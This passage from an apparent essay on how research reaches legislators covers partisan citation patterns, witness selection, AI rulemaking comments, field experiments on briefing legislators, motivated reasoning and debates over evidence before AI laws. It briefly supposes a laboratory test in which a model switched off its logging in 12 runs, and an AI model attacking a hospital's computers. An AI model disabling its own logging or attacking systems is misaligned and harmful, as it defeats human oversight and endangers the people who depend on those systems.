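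The parties differ much less in the quality of the papers they choose. Of the papers that only Democratic committees cited, 48% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 44% of those that only Republican committees cited. The Journalist's Resource mistakenly reports these figures as shares of peer-reviewed science. Preprints, which researchers post publicly before peer review, made up only 1.4% of the Democratic papers and 1.8% of the Republican ones.

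### The papers that both parties cite

Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, found that both sides cited 6.70% of 191,244 distinct papers, compared with the 14.08% expected by chance. The two articles also report different rates for Congress and for think tanks, so readers should not treat the change from one article to the other as a trend.

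The papers that both sides used are unusually prominent. On average, scientists cited them 63 times as often as a typical paper in the same field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side used. The shared papers also received more media attention, were older when policy documents cited them, and were less often preprints. These differences remained substantial when Furnas and Wang compared each shared paper with one on nearly the same topic that only one side used.

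Think-tank documents that cite shared papers receive 36.9% more citations from other policy documents than those that cite only one side's science, after adjustment for subject, year and the think tank that produced them. The difference is 65.0% for right-of-centre think tanks and 25.6% for left-of-centre ones. Furnas and Wang suggest that citing shared papers may add credibility. It is just as possible that careful analysts both read more widely and write reports that others want to cite.

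A shared citation does not prove agreement. In *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026), Furnas says that one side may sometimes cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably. In the invented example, Senators Cruz and Dean would count as a bipartisan success because they cited the same laboratory report, even though they did so for opposite purposes.

Papers cited by both parties are concentrated in economics and markets, taxation, healthcare costs and drug pricing, and are scarce on environmental governance, race, gender and inequality. In energy, pharmacology and economics, the parties' citations overlap about half as much as they would by chance, compared with only 20 to 25% as much in computer science. Because the data end before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the computer science figure mostly reflects research on topics other than frontier AI. Even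 so, a typical frontier AI paper is a recent computer science paper, often a preprint, and each of these traits is associated with less shared citation.

### Whom Congress invites to speak

Witnesses supply many of the citations in hearing documents, so the choice of witnesses affects which research gets cited. *How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) uses the largest record of witnesses, covering 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018. It groups them by the type of organisation they came from and finds that the mix varies over time and between committees.

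Committees consider more than expertise when they choose these witnesses. In a later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, the same three political scientists argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape what information legislators collect. This gives party leaders and interest groups a chance to influence that information. If so, a party starts selecting research when it decides whom to invite, well before anyone picks a quotation for a speech. The studies a senator hears about in committee could be only those that her party's leaders found convenient.

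Furnas and colleagues point out that committees hold fewer hearings and call notably fewer witnesses than they used to. They suggest that committees with less expertise of their own now rely more on outside research in each hearing, which would help explain why citations of science have risen.

### What evidence reaches AI policymakers?

No published study appears to have counted which AI research legislators cite and compared the parties. The nearest large count concerns written comments to federal agencies, which anyone can send when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information. Agencies must by law consider comments on proposed rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 substantial comments from 40 such proceedings on AI. Although these comments did not go to legislators, they are informative because many of the companies, universities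 and advocacy groups that write them also lobby Congress.

A language model extracted the citations from each comment. In a hand-labelled sample, about four fifths of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations actually present. The table compares comments of equal length.

| Commenter | Citations per comment, relative to business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 |
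| Civil society organisations | 2.32 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 |
| Businesses | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. This is evidence against the common fear that AI companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature, at least in public comments. Companies can also reach regulators in other ways, including private meetings, and they may see no need to cite research when they hold the data themselves.

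Tran and colleagues are too generous when they call the civil society groups "honest brokers" (people who widen a policymaker's options) for citing many kinds of source. The two minimum-wage documents show that a long list of references can be entirely one-sided, and Tran and colleagues did not examine what each citation was for.

Of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis, 55.8% cited their own organisation's work at least once, but just 38 of them made 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. These were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions, so self-citation was concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry. An official who reads several comments from this group may mistake repeated citations of the same few authors for independent support. Businesses cited their own research papers less often than universities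 did, but 64.1% of those they did cite were preprints.

Preprints made up 41.9% of citations to research articles in the AI comments, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. In the congressional data the share was below 2%, a very large difference even allowing for the different years and subjects covered. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, and other scholars increasingly accept them. Miura and Sakata (2026) found in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* that nearly one in five journal articles cited at least one preprint at the peak in 2021. Of the 921 different preprints in the AI comments, 43.5% later passed peer review, and some of the others are probably still awaiting it. Legislators who treat all unreviewed work as unreliable would have to ignore a large part of the field, but peer review is one of the few quality checks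 that a non-specialist can use.

Tran and colleagues say that their share nearly matches a finding by Suh and Byrne (2025), who reported that the citation of preprints in "AI policy" work rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. The match is mostly a coincidence. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), an earlier version of that study, searched an index of academic journals for articles with the keywords "AI" and "policy", so it covers scholarly papers and not laws or government reports. It then counted the share of articles that cited arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, at least once. For the United States, that share rose from 2.78% in 2015 to 37.78% in 2024. If 40% of articles each cited one preprint among 50 references, preprints would make up only 0.8% of citations. The study shows that scholars of AI policy now use preprints widely,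 but it does not count how often policymakers do. Suh and colleagues do say that American policy documents cite preprints and that official European texts still rely on peer-reviewed work, but they support this with a few examples.

### AI hearings, and what a citation count would miss

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) closely examines six congressional hearings, the "Oversight of AI" series that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly representatives of the technology industry. This is hard to confirm because she reports 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, and she counts the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as partly industry.

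Leach concludes that shared assumptions stood in for evidence at the hearings. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not yet do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caution. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the same hearing that he had estimated the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, and Leach notes that he did not explain how. Her account is one critic's interpretation and includes no counts. The senators she quotes on these points are all Democrats, so it does not compare the parties.

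In *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, Chamber of Progress, a technology-industry coalition, compared what the two parties said in the 2023 AI hearings. It found that Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, and Democrats to raise discrimination, misinformation and jobs. These are topics rather than studies, but parties that worry about different things will probably look for different research, as the think tanks did on the minimum wage.

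Applying the method of Furnas and colleagues to AI bills would not fill the gap, because it would miss much of the relevant evidence. The method finds scientific papers by their DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign, but laboratories that test models often post the results on their own websites without one. Of the 26,540 sources that Tran and colleagues classified, 54% were websites and only 20% were research articles. The websites include technical reports, company blogs and news stories, and nobody has yet separated the serious tests from the rest.

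Spoken evidence is even harder to count. If the invented laboratory's director described the 12 runs to the state senate in person, without a written reference, a citation database would record no research for that hearing. It would also miss a senator repeating the number in a later speech. The database could therefore rank a hearing where many model testers spoke below one where a single witness attached a long bibliography.

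A proper count for AI would start from transcripts and record every study or test that anyone mentions, including those without a DOI. It would separate legislators' citations from witnesses' and note each speaker's own party. Even then, the count could not by itself distinguish instrumental from strategic use. Researchers have barely begun this work at the state level. Matthew Motta, a health policy scholar at Boston University, told The Journalist's Resource that the main obstacle to studying state legislatures is the lack of comparable data. This gap matters for frontier AI because California's legislature has passed a law on it.

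## Does research change legislators' positions?

Field experiments come closer than citation counts to showing whether research changes legislators' positions. Researchers randomly choose which legislators receive a piece of research, then compare what the two groups do. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in what they do is probably an effect of the research. Only a handful of these experiments have involved real bills.

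### A lottery over sixteen bills

In early 2015 Adam Zelizer, then a doctoral student at Columbia University, became an unpaid intern for the Veterans Caucus in an unnamed Southern state legislature. A caucus is an informal group of legislators with a shared interest, usually from both parties. Zelizer wrote one-page reports on 16 pending veterans' bills and arranged meetings with 76 of the 99 members of the lower house. He spent about 15 minutes with each member discussing four of the bills, drawn at random for that member (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*).

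One bill concerned a state scholarship that stopped paying after a fixed number of course credits. Students training as military officers took extra courses, so they hit the limit a term or two before graduating. The bill would have exempted those courses. Zelizer's report covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost of at least $200,000 a year. It listed the bill's sponsors but not the interest groups that supported it.

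Zelizer then checked which members cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly signed on as supporters. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, which his briefings pointed out. The table shows that bill separately from the rest, with figures calculated from the totals and percentages he reports.

| Bills | Cosponsored without a briefing | Cosponsored after a briefing |
|---|---|---|
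| All 16 | 74 of 912 (8.1%) | 41 of 304 (13.5%) |
| The flawed bill | 43 of 55 (78%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| The other 15 | 31 of 857 (3.6%) | 28 of 283 (9.9%) |

The journal version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018), emphasises that briefings raised cosponsorship by 60%. In absolute terms, the increase was about 5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4). Zelizer said on a Niskanen Center podcast that he had to talk to 20 legislators to gain one cosponsor, but that is the rate for a single bill. Each quarter-hour meeting covered four bills, so the 76 meetings produced about 15 extra cosponsorships, or one for every five meetings.

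Of the 21 members who had heard about the error in the flawed bill, 16 voted for it, compared with 51 of the 55 who had not. The sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote, so some briefed members may have stayed wary for a reason that no longer applied. Zelizer singled out this bill only afterwards, and the numbers are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference.

### Persuasion, or less homework?

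Few members probably had a view on credit limits for trainee officers before an intern visited them. The experiment therefore shows research helping legislators take a position where they had none, which is easier than getting them to abandon one they already hold.

The increase in cosponsorship after Zelizer's briefings may not show persuasion. As the subsidy theory would suggest, a member who would have liked the scholarship bill anyway could now support it without reading it. The results partly fit this account. Zelizer measured how often each member had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among members with an average rate, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%, but it made little difference to members who rarely supported that sponsor. The briefings therefore polarised the chamber slightly, because they added support mainly from members already inclined to back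 the bill.

A briefing could also have worked just by reminding members that a bill existed. Zelizer tested this by looking at bills that reached the floor, which every member must have heard of by then. The effect was 5.8 points for those bills and 5.2 for the rest, so a reminder alone is an unlikely explanation. A cleaner test would have included members whom he visited and told about a bill but gave no research. Without that group, the flawed bill is the best evidence that the content mattered, since a friendly reminder should have raised support for it too.

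The members were also unusually short of information. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. The legislature had earlier abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs, and the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored then fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. The drop fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory of committees, though other things changed at the same time. A single page from an intern can matter a great deal when legislators get little other analysis.

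### What legislators pass on to each other

Most members of this legislature shared office suites, so Zelizer could also test whether a briefing's effect spread to officemates. He repeated the experiment in 2016 with 16 new bills and combined the data from both years. For each bill, the lottery determined whether a member, an officemate, both or neither received a briefing.

| Who had the briefing | Cosponsorship | Estimated effect after adjustment |
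|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.4% | – |
| Only the member | 20.8% | 4.5 points |
| Only the officemate | 19.1% | 3.5 points |
| Both | 19.7% | 11.8 points |

The two columns of numbers look very different because the second year's lottery, by chance, assigned more briefings to popular bills. When Zelizer corrected for this by comparing members' decisions on the same bill, the effect on an officemate was 79% as large as the effect on the member who had the briefing. He put it at about 60% on the podcast, when discussing the later published article. Both figures are imprecise because the uncertainty in each effect is large compared with the effect itself. The especially large effect when both members had a briefing is based on only 88 observations.

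The officemate effect was 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor and 0.3 points for bills that died in committee. This suggests that members ask a colleague only when they have to vote, which is consistent with Fong's research on committee members. Someone with research to share may therefore reach more legislators by briefing one member of each office just before a vote.

In Zelizer's third experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members chose bills at random for extra discussion at its meetings. The discussion raised support for those bills, most strongly among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. This result is more encouraging than the polarising effect of the private briefings, though Zelizer could only speculate about the reason. Members may assume the worst about a bill from the other party until they hear its sponsor explain it.

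### The same facts from an advocate

The 2016 experiment also compared two messengers. A veterans' advocate, who was a disabled veteran, former intern in the legislature and local television host, was assigned to brief 24 randomly chosen members in person. The caucus staffer was assigned to brief another 29 with the same information. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, report that the staffer's briefings raised cosponsorship by about 4 points after adjustment, while the advocate's had no detectable effect.

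Calvert's argument about biased advisers roughly implies this difference. Everyone knew that the veteran would favour bills for veterans, so members learned nothing new from his support, whereas the staffer explained that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills. But the comparison involves only one advocate and one staffer, and the staffer was Zelizer himself. Camp and colleagues attribute the difference to the credibility of nonpartisan staff, but it could equally be because Zelizer was better at explaining bills or worked in the building every day.

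The other three experiments took place between 2016 and 2018 in a Northeastern state with a well-paid, year-round legislature. In two of them, a private college's lobbyist asked more than 200 legislators to tweet their support for student aid and building grants, and also sent a randomly chosen group of them a one-page research report. The report made them no more likely to tweet. In the last experiment, the president of a college association emailed some of 196 legislators and did not contact the rest. Nobody in either group tweeted.

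These are weak tests of research because legislators get a lot of email and may support a grant without tweeting about it. Camp and colleagues also mention an experiment by Grose and colleagues (2022) in which lobbyists changed legislators' stated positions only when they took a legislator's staffer out to dinner instead of making the same case in the capitol building. These results suggest that personal contact matters a good deal and that a one-page report sent by email does very little. But contact is not always enough, since the advocate met nearly all the members assigned to him and still failed.

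### Researchers on call in Congress

The largest experiment in Congress tested a service that puts legislators in touch with researchers. In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), Crowley, Scott and colleagues recruited 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers who worked on children and families. In offices chosen by lottery, a policy specialist asked staff what they needed to know, matched them with a team of trained researchers and set up meetings. The other offices received only publicly available research summaries.

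Over six months, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which contained language about research. Crowley and colleagues report that "23.30% more" of the offices with the service introduced at least one bill with such language, but they do not make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. Across all the offices, the share was 65%. If the groups were equal in size, the shares with and without the service were about 77% and 54% on the first reading, or about 72% and 58% on the second, which is a large effect either way.

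The meaning of these results is less certain because the coders counted a bill as using research if it cited findings or merely called for a new study. Legislators may order a study to learn something or, as Weiss described, to delay. Staff who had the service rated research 7% more highly for understanding issues (conceptual use), but not for making specific decisions or defending existing positions. Nobody measured whether an office changed its position on a bill.

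Stronger evidence of changed decisions comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they revised their beliefs after seeing the results. In a separate experiment, some mayors learned of research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

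That is instrumental use in the strict sense, but by mayors rather than legislators. A mayor can order the letters without assembling a majority, and collects the extra revenue if they work. The policy is also cheap, and hardly anyone opposes it. A state senator who finds a study of AI incidents just as convincing still has only one vote, and may never find out whether the resulting law worked.

### Politicians who already have a view

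When evidence bears on an issue where positions are already settled, politicians often judge it by whether it supports what they believe. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) tested it in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The researchers showed the politicians simple user satisfaction figures for two providers of a service and asked which had done better. Politicians who favoured private provision were more likely to misread figures that favoured the public provider, and supporters of public provision made the opposite mistake.

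More evidence made the politicians rely more on their prior attitudes, though Baekgaard and colleagues had expected it to overcome this bias. This may be because a longer list of figures gives readers more to interpret, and so more chances to find a reason to discount what they dislike. The finding suggests that sending more reports to an opponent of an AI bill may not win them over if earlier ones have failed.

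Having to justify a judgement did not help either. In *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* (2020), Christensen and Moynihan asked politicians to explain their evaluations, a technique psychologists use to make people more careful. The politicians then relied more on their attitudes and less on the information, and they resisted such corrections more than the public did. This may be because politicians spend much of their working lives justifying positions and do the same when asked to explain an evaluation.

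*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2022) describes a national survey experiment with state and local officials in the United States. Lee showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, some more welcome to Democrats and others to Republicans. Officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party.

These results are compatible if the form of the evidence matters. The Danish politicians had to draw a conclusion from figures themselves, which left room for bias, while Lee's officials read a conclusion that experts had already agreed on. Disputing an expert consensus takes more effort than misreading a table. The subjects and countries also differed, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, a legislator who dislikes regulation will be easier to persuade with a clear statement from researchers who normally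 disagree with each other than with raw test results.

The officials also did not have to defend their survey answers to donors or party leaders. Lee's findings are good evidence that officials can learn from experts, but they don't show how often a changed opinion lasts until a vote.

### Who opens an email about AI?

The best-known experiment on AI tested ways to get a legislator's attention, which has to happen before any persuasion. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Some offered expert information with a fact sheet, others told a story, and a control message only gave background on the think tank and a link to its website. Half of the messages stressed economic and technological competition,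 and half stressed ethics. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting link clicks and registration for or attendance at a webinar that December. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. They conclude that stories worked as well as expertise, and that ethical and economic messages worked equally well. A later article for the London School of Economics, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), adds that the ethical messages worked in both parties.

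Those percentages are relative increases, and neither the abstract nor the LSE article gives the share of control offices that engaged. The size of the effect in practice depends on that share. If 5% of control offices had engaged, expert information would have raised the figure to 6.4%, or one extra office for every 71 emails. If 20% had engaged, it would have raised the figure to 25.6%, or one extra office for every 18 emails. With the 5% share, the difference between facts and stories would be 0.3 percentage points.

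Some of the increase may also come from the links themselves, because a fact sheet or a story about a wrongful arrest is more inviting to click on than an organisation's home page. The comparison between stories and expertise is fairer, since both gave the reader something about AI to open.

Even a large increase in engagement would be weak evidence that legislators changed their positions. The person who clicks may be an assistant clearing an inbox. An opponent of regulation could open the fact sheet to prepare her arguments and would count as engaged, just as a supporter would. The emails did not ask anyone to support a bill, so there was no position to compare before and after. Attending a webinar takes more commitment than clicking a link, but it still only shows interest. The experiment is useful evidence about how to get busy legislators to pay attention to AI, but it does not prove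 that stories persuade them about it.

Offices engaged more with the email if their legislature had more resources or their state had less experience of AI policy. Legislatures with few staff were the hardest to reach, though they probably needed the help most.

### How often is the question still open?

If research mostly sways undecided legislators, its influence depends on how often legislators are undecided. In a study of congressional staff by Akerlof and colleagues, only 19% of the recorded uses of science concerned issues on which the office had no settled position. Faunalytics notes that research on congressional committees in the 1980s found about 17%. The exact share is uncertain because Fancy Comma reports that Akerlof gave 30% in a 2024 talk.

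Staff also found research hardest to use when the office was still undecided. Lack of time was an obstacle for 94% of them in those cases, compared with 67% when they were supporting an existing position. They also had more trouble finding information and knowing whom to ask when the office was undecided. Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) had predicted this in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking*, reasoning that advocacy groups supply less information on issues that don't divide the parties. The veterans' bills were issues of this kind, with no lobbyists and no committee. An office that could still change its position has to find studies itself, without the allies who send them to offices defending a position.

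The 68 science fellows in the study faced fewer of these obstacles, but more than half said other considerations outweighed the science.

### Frontier AI in 2021 and in late 2026

Across the experiments, research influenced politicians most clearly when the issue was obscure, the parties had not taken sides, the messenger seemed neutral and the decision was at an early stage. These conditions are plausible, but researchers have randomised only the messenger, and only in one small comparison. The other conditions are inferred from where the successful experiments took place. Zelizer chose bipartisan, broadly popular subjects so that his work would not affect contested laws. No one has shown that the same experiment fails on a bitterly disputed bill, though Zelizer expects smaller effects there, at least for cues between colleagues, because members already know more about such bills.

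In late 2021, AI met all four conditions fairly well. ChatGPT was a year from release, most state legislatures had done little about AI, and the emails to state offices came from a nonpartisan think tank. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes early American policymaking on AI as apparently bipartisan. But there were almost no bills on frontier AI for legislators to form a position on. The emails discussed facial recognition errors and competition with China, which were real issues but had little to do with the catastrophic risks that later laws address.

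By late 2026, frontier AI is no longer obscure. Developers have publicly warned legislators about their own products, serious incidents have made the news, and many members have taken positions on AI that would be awkward to reverse. The Danish results are relevant here because a member with a record to defend has a reason to read new evidence selectively.

The party line on AI regulation is hard to judge. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Republicans have continued to disagree about regulation. Legislators have more freedom to follow the evidence when their party is divided. That freedom may not last, and Republican officials' lower trust in scientists could limit how far they follow the evidence.

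Neutral messengers are also scarcer than they were in 2021. A legislator then might have heard about AI from one think tank, but she now hears from developers, trade associations and safety groups, and she can place most of them on one side of the debate. The veterans' experiment suggests that she is more likely to believe a test result from a committee's nonpartisan staff than the same result from the group that commissioned it.

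California has enacted a frontier AI law, so its legislators are mostly defending or revising choices they have already made, while many other states have yet to make any. In a letter in Issues in Science and Technology, members of Akerlof's team argue that emerging technologies give researchers a good opportunity while the parties have not yet divided over them. They warn that such opportunities rarely look like the charged disputes that make the news.

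That advice applies to individual clauses of a bill as well as to whole subjects. A state senator may have said repeatedly in public that she wants AI companies under control and still have no opinion on whether a developer should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, or whether the duty should cover models used only in-house. On those questions she is much like the members who had never thought about credit limits for trainee officers, and a short conversation with someone she trusts could well decide her view.

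## Why do some technical disputes survive more research?

In the early 1980s hydrologists began estimating how fast water seeps through the rock at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury nuclear waste. Their first estimates were 4 to 10 millimetres a year. Later studies put the rate between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, low enough to meet the safety standard, and that range held for over a decade. Under pressure from critics, the Department of Energy then dug a tunnel and sampled the rock directly. Water in the samples contained isotopes from Cold War bomb tests, so it had travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Combined estimates from seven outside experts put the rate between 1 and 30 millimetres.

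In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) uses Yucca Mountain to argue that when a lot is at stake, more research often increases uncertainty and disagreement, contrary to what most people expect. He doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest or bad at science, and his reasons apply fairly well to arguments about AI.

### Enough sound science for both sides

Research on a complex problem produces so many accurate findings that each side can build a respectable case from them. Sarewitz calls this an "excess of objectivity". He means more than cherry-picking, because even a fair-minded summary of a problem like climate change has to leave out most of the relevant facts. The two think-tank papers on the minimum wage could both have been entirely accurate.

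Scientists' training also affects which facts they think important. In 2001 two ecologists reported that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties. Their harshest critics were mostly plant genetic engineers, who objected that the laboratory methods were too crude. An ecologist who studies how genes move between plants agreed that part of the work was weak, but thought the main finding was well supported. Sarewitz suggests that genetic engineers look for intended effects and ecologists look for unintended ones. Experts on AI differ in a similar way. A security researcher looks for the worst thing someone could make a model do, while an economist looks for a law's average effect on firms, so a legislator may learn a lot from both and still not know how to vote.

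High stakes make these disputes harder to settle. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95% probability that a mid-size earthquake would strike a thinly populated stretch of the San Andreas fault by 1993. It had not come by the end of 2003. Sarewitz thinks a similar forecast for San Francisco would have drawn in more experts and more critics, who would have challenged a claim of 95%.

He is less convincing on whether research causes the controversy. *The Trouble With Climate Science* (2010), an article in Slate, observed that the American dispute over global warming was more bitter than ever after 20 years and $25 billion of government research. But governments pay for research on subjects that people are already fighting about, so research spending and controversy would rise together even if the research did not make the dispute worse.

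### Tobacco and ozone

Some disputes last because somebody pays to prolong them. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A year later a cancer doctor told Congress: "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as an example of what it calls the "Deny and Delay Playbook". The paper takes this history from Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt*, which describes how industries promoted biased science to cast doubt on a danger, then told the public that the evidence was too weak to act on. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco, helped run his company's campaign in the 1960s and 1970s. He later broke with the company and called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction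 and delay".

To a legislator, manufactured doubt looks much like honest doubt, because in both cases qualified people disagree and somebody asks for another study. A company's private files can show which kind it is, but they usually become public long after the vote.

The ozone layer is the best counterexample to Sarewitz's argument. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to restrict CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying it. Sarewitz says in a footnote that the science was unusually easy because the damage had one main cause. He adds that governments were ready to cut CFCs before scientists had answered the major questions, and that the chemical company DuPont had invented alternatives.

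That explains the treaty well, but it doesn't fully explain DuPont's decision. In early March 1988 the company told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a NASA-led panel reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The alternatives made this affordable, but the panel's report best explains the timing. Research changed an opponent's position here, when the problem had one main cause, the answer could be measured, and conceding had become fairly cheap. Legislators can't do much about the first two conditions, but they can make an AI rule less expensive to accept.

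### Advocates, brokers and coalitions

Roger Pielke Jr, an American political scientist, separates disputes by whether people want the same thing. His book on scientists in politics, *The Honest Broker* (2007), contrasts "tornado politics" with "abortion politics". As Pannell Discussions' *111* (2007) tells it, everyone in a building wants to survive an approaching tornado, so good information about its path more or less decides whether they should go down to the basement. No finding about pregnancy would settle the argument over abortion in the same way. Responding to an AI model that is attacking a hospital's computers is tornado politics, while deciding how much economic growth to give up for a smaller chance of disaster is closer to abortion politics.

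Pielke also distinguishes the roles a scientist can play. An issue advocate tries to reduce the available choices, often to one. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke considers this advocacy a healthy part of democracy. An honest broker tries to expand the choices, or at least clarify them, so that decision-makers can apply their own values, according to a definition quoted in *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007). Pielke compares the roles to two ways of answering a visitor who asks where to eat, an example repeated in *American Scientist*. The advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and the broker provides information about all the restaurants.

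Suppose the director of the invented laboratory testifies about the 12 runs in which the model switched off its logging. As an advocate, she would urge the senate to pass the bill. As a broker, she would describe what might happen if the senate required incident reports only after a sale, extended the duty to in-house models, ordered outside audits, or waited for a second laboratory to repeat the test. Pielke's main worry is "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists present a political case as pure science. As in the Crawford-Sobel model, legislators can't correct for a bias they don't know about.

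No broker can list every option, and choosing which ones to leave out is a mild form of advocacy. Honest brokers are more often organisations than individuals, according to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans*, perhaps because members who disagree can at least notice what their colleagues have omitted.

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith took a longer view in the 1980s with the advocacy coalition framework, which follows a dispute for ten years or more. An advocacy coalition consists of legislators, officials, lobbyists, scientists and journalists who share beliefs about a policy and coordinate what they do. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, describe three layers of belief, to which the AI examples here are an addition:

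- Deep core: general values, such as how far the state should restrain business.
- Policy core: beliefs about the subject, such as whether frontier AI developers need a law of their own.
- Secondary: narrower beliefs, such as whether a developer should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days.

People are expected to give up secondary beliefs first. They also tend to exaggerate how powerful and malicious their opponents are, which Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith call the "devil shift".

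The framework predicts that one coalition will learn from another mainly when conflict is moderate, because people ignore each other when little is at stake and defend their positions when too much is. Learning is also more likely when professional standards govern the debate and it takes place in a forum prestigious enough that experts from both sides have to attend. Accepted data and theory help, as does a subject from the natural world, because natural systems don't change their behaviour to influence the debate. Even if neither coalition learns anything, research can affect policy through "policy brokers", people whose main concern is to keep the conflict under control and reach a reasonable settlement.

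The evidence for these predictions is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a 2009 review that found that learning inside a coalition tends to reinforce its members' existing beliefs, while results on learning between coalitions varied. One study found opponents changing policy core beliefs, which the framework does not expect. Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, makes the more modest point that the political setting affects how people use research. In an intense conflict, a coalition uses it to rally allies and argue with opponents. Research is more likely to change a decision in a professional forum where coalitions cooperate.

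AI has had no such forum, according to Bommasani's *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). He proposes that NeurIPS, an AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, borrow methods from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. IPCC authors discuss a question until they agree, and use fixed terms for likelihood to report what remains uncertain. NeurIPS has enough prestige for this role, but it depends heavily on money from AI companies. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this, but a senator who distrusts the companies may still not accept the conference's conclusions. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, inspired partly by the IPCC.

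### How much evidence should come before an AI law?

The *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts under Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may pass useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people unprotected when the danger arrives.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues bluntly for waiting. His firm invests in technology companies, so he has money at stake. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," he said at an event that Fortune (2024) reported. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) points out that existing rules for computer systems already cover AI. He thinks legislators should add to them only once they understand AI's "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to that of earlier technology. He also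 argues that past alarms have often been wrong. Many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats. Others predicted that deepfakes would distort the 2024 presidential election, but he saw no meaningful example of it.

Acting on a false alarm also does harm. A podcast from the firm a16z argues that rules on how companies develop AI are hard to define and soon become outdated. It says such rules discourage firms from releasing models openly, favour large companies over start-ups, and push developers towards Chinese models, and it argues for punishing harmful uses instead. A law is also hard to repeal once large firms have paid to comply and their smaller rivals have not.

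Some politicians and computer scientists share this view with investors. Casper and colleagues quote Democratic members of Congress and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who objected to a 2024 state bill partly because it lacked an empirical basis. They also quote the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster from human-level AI because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

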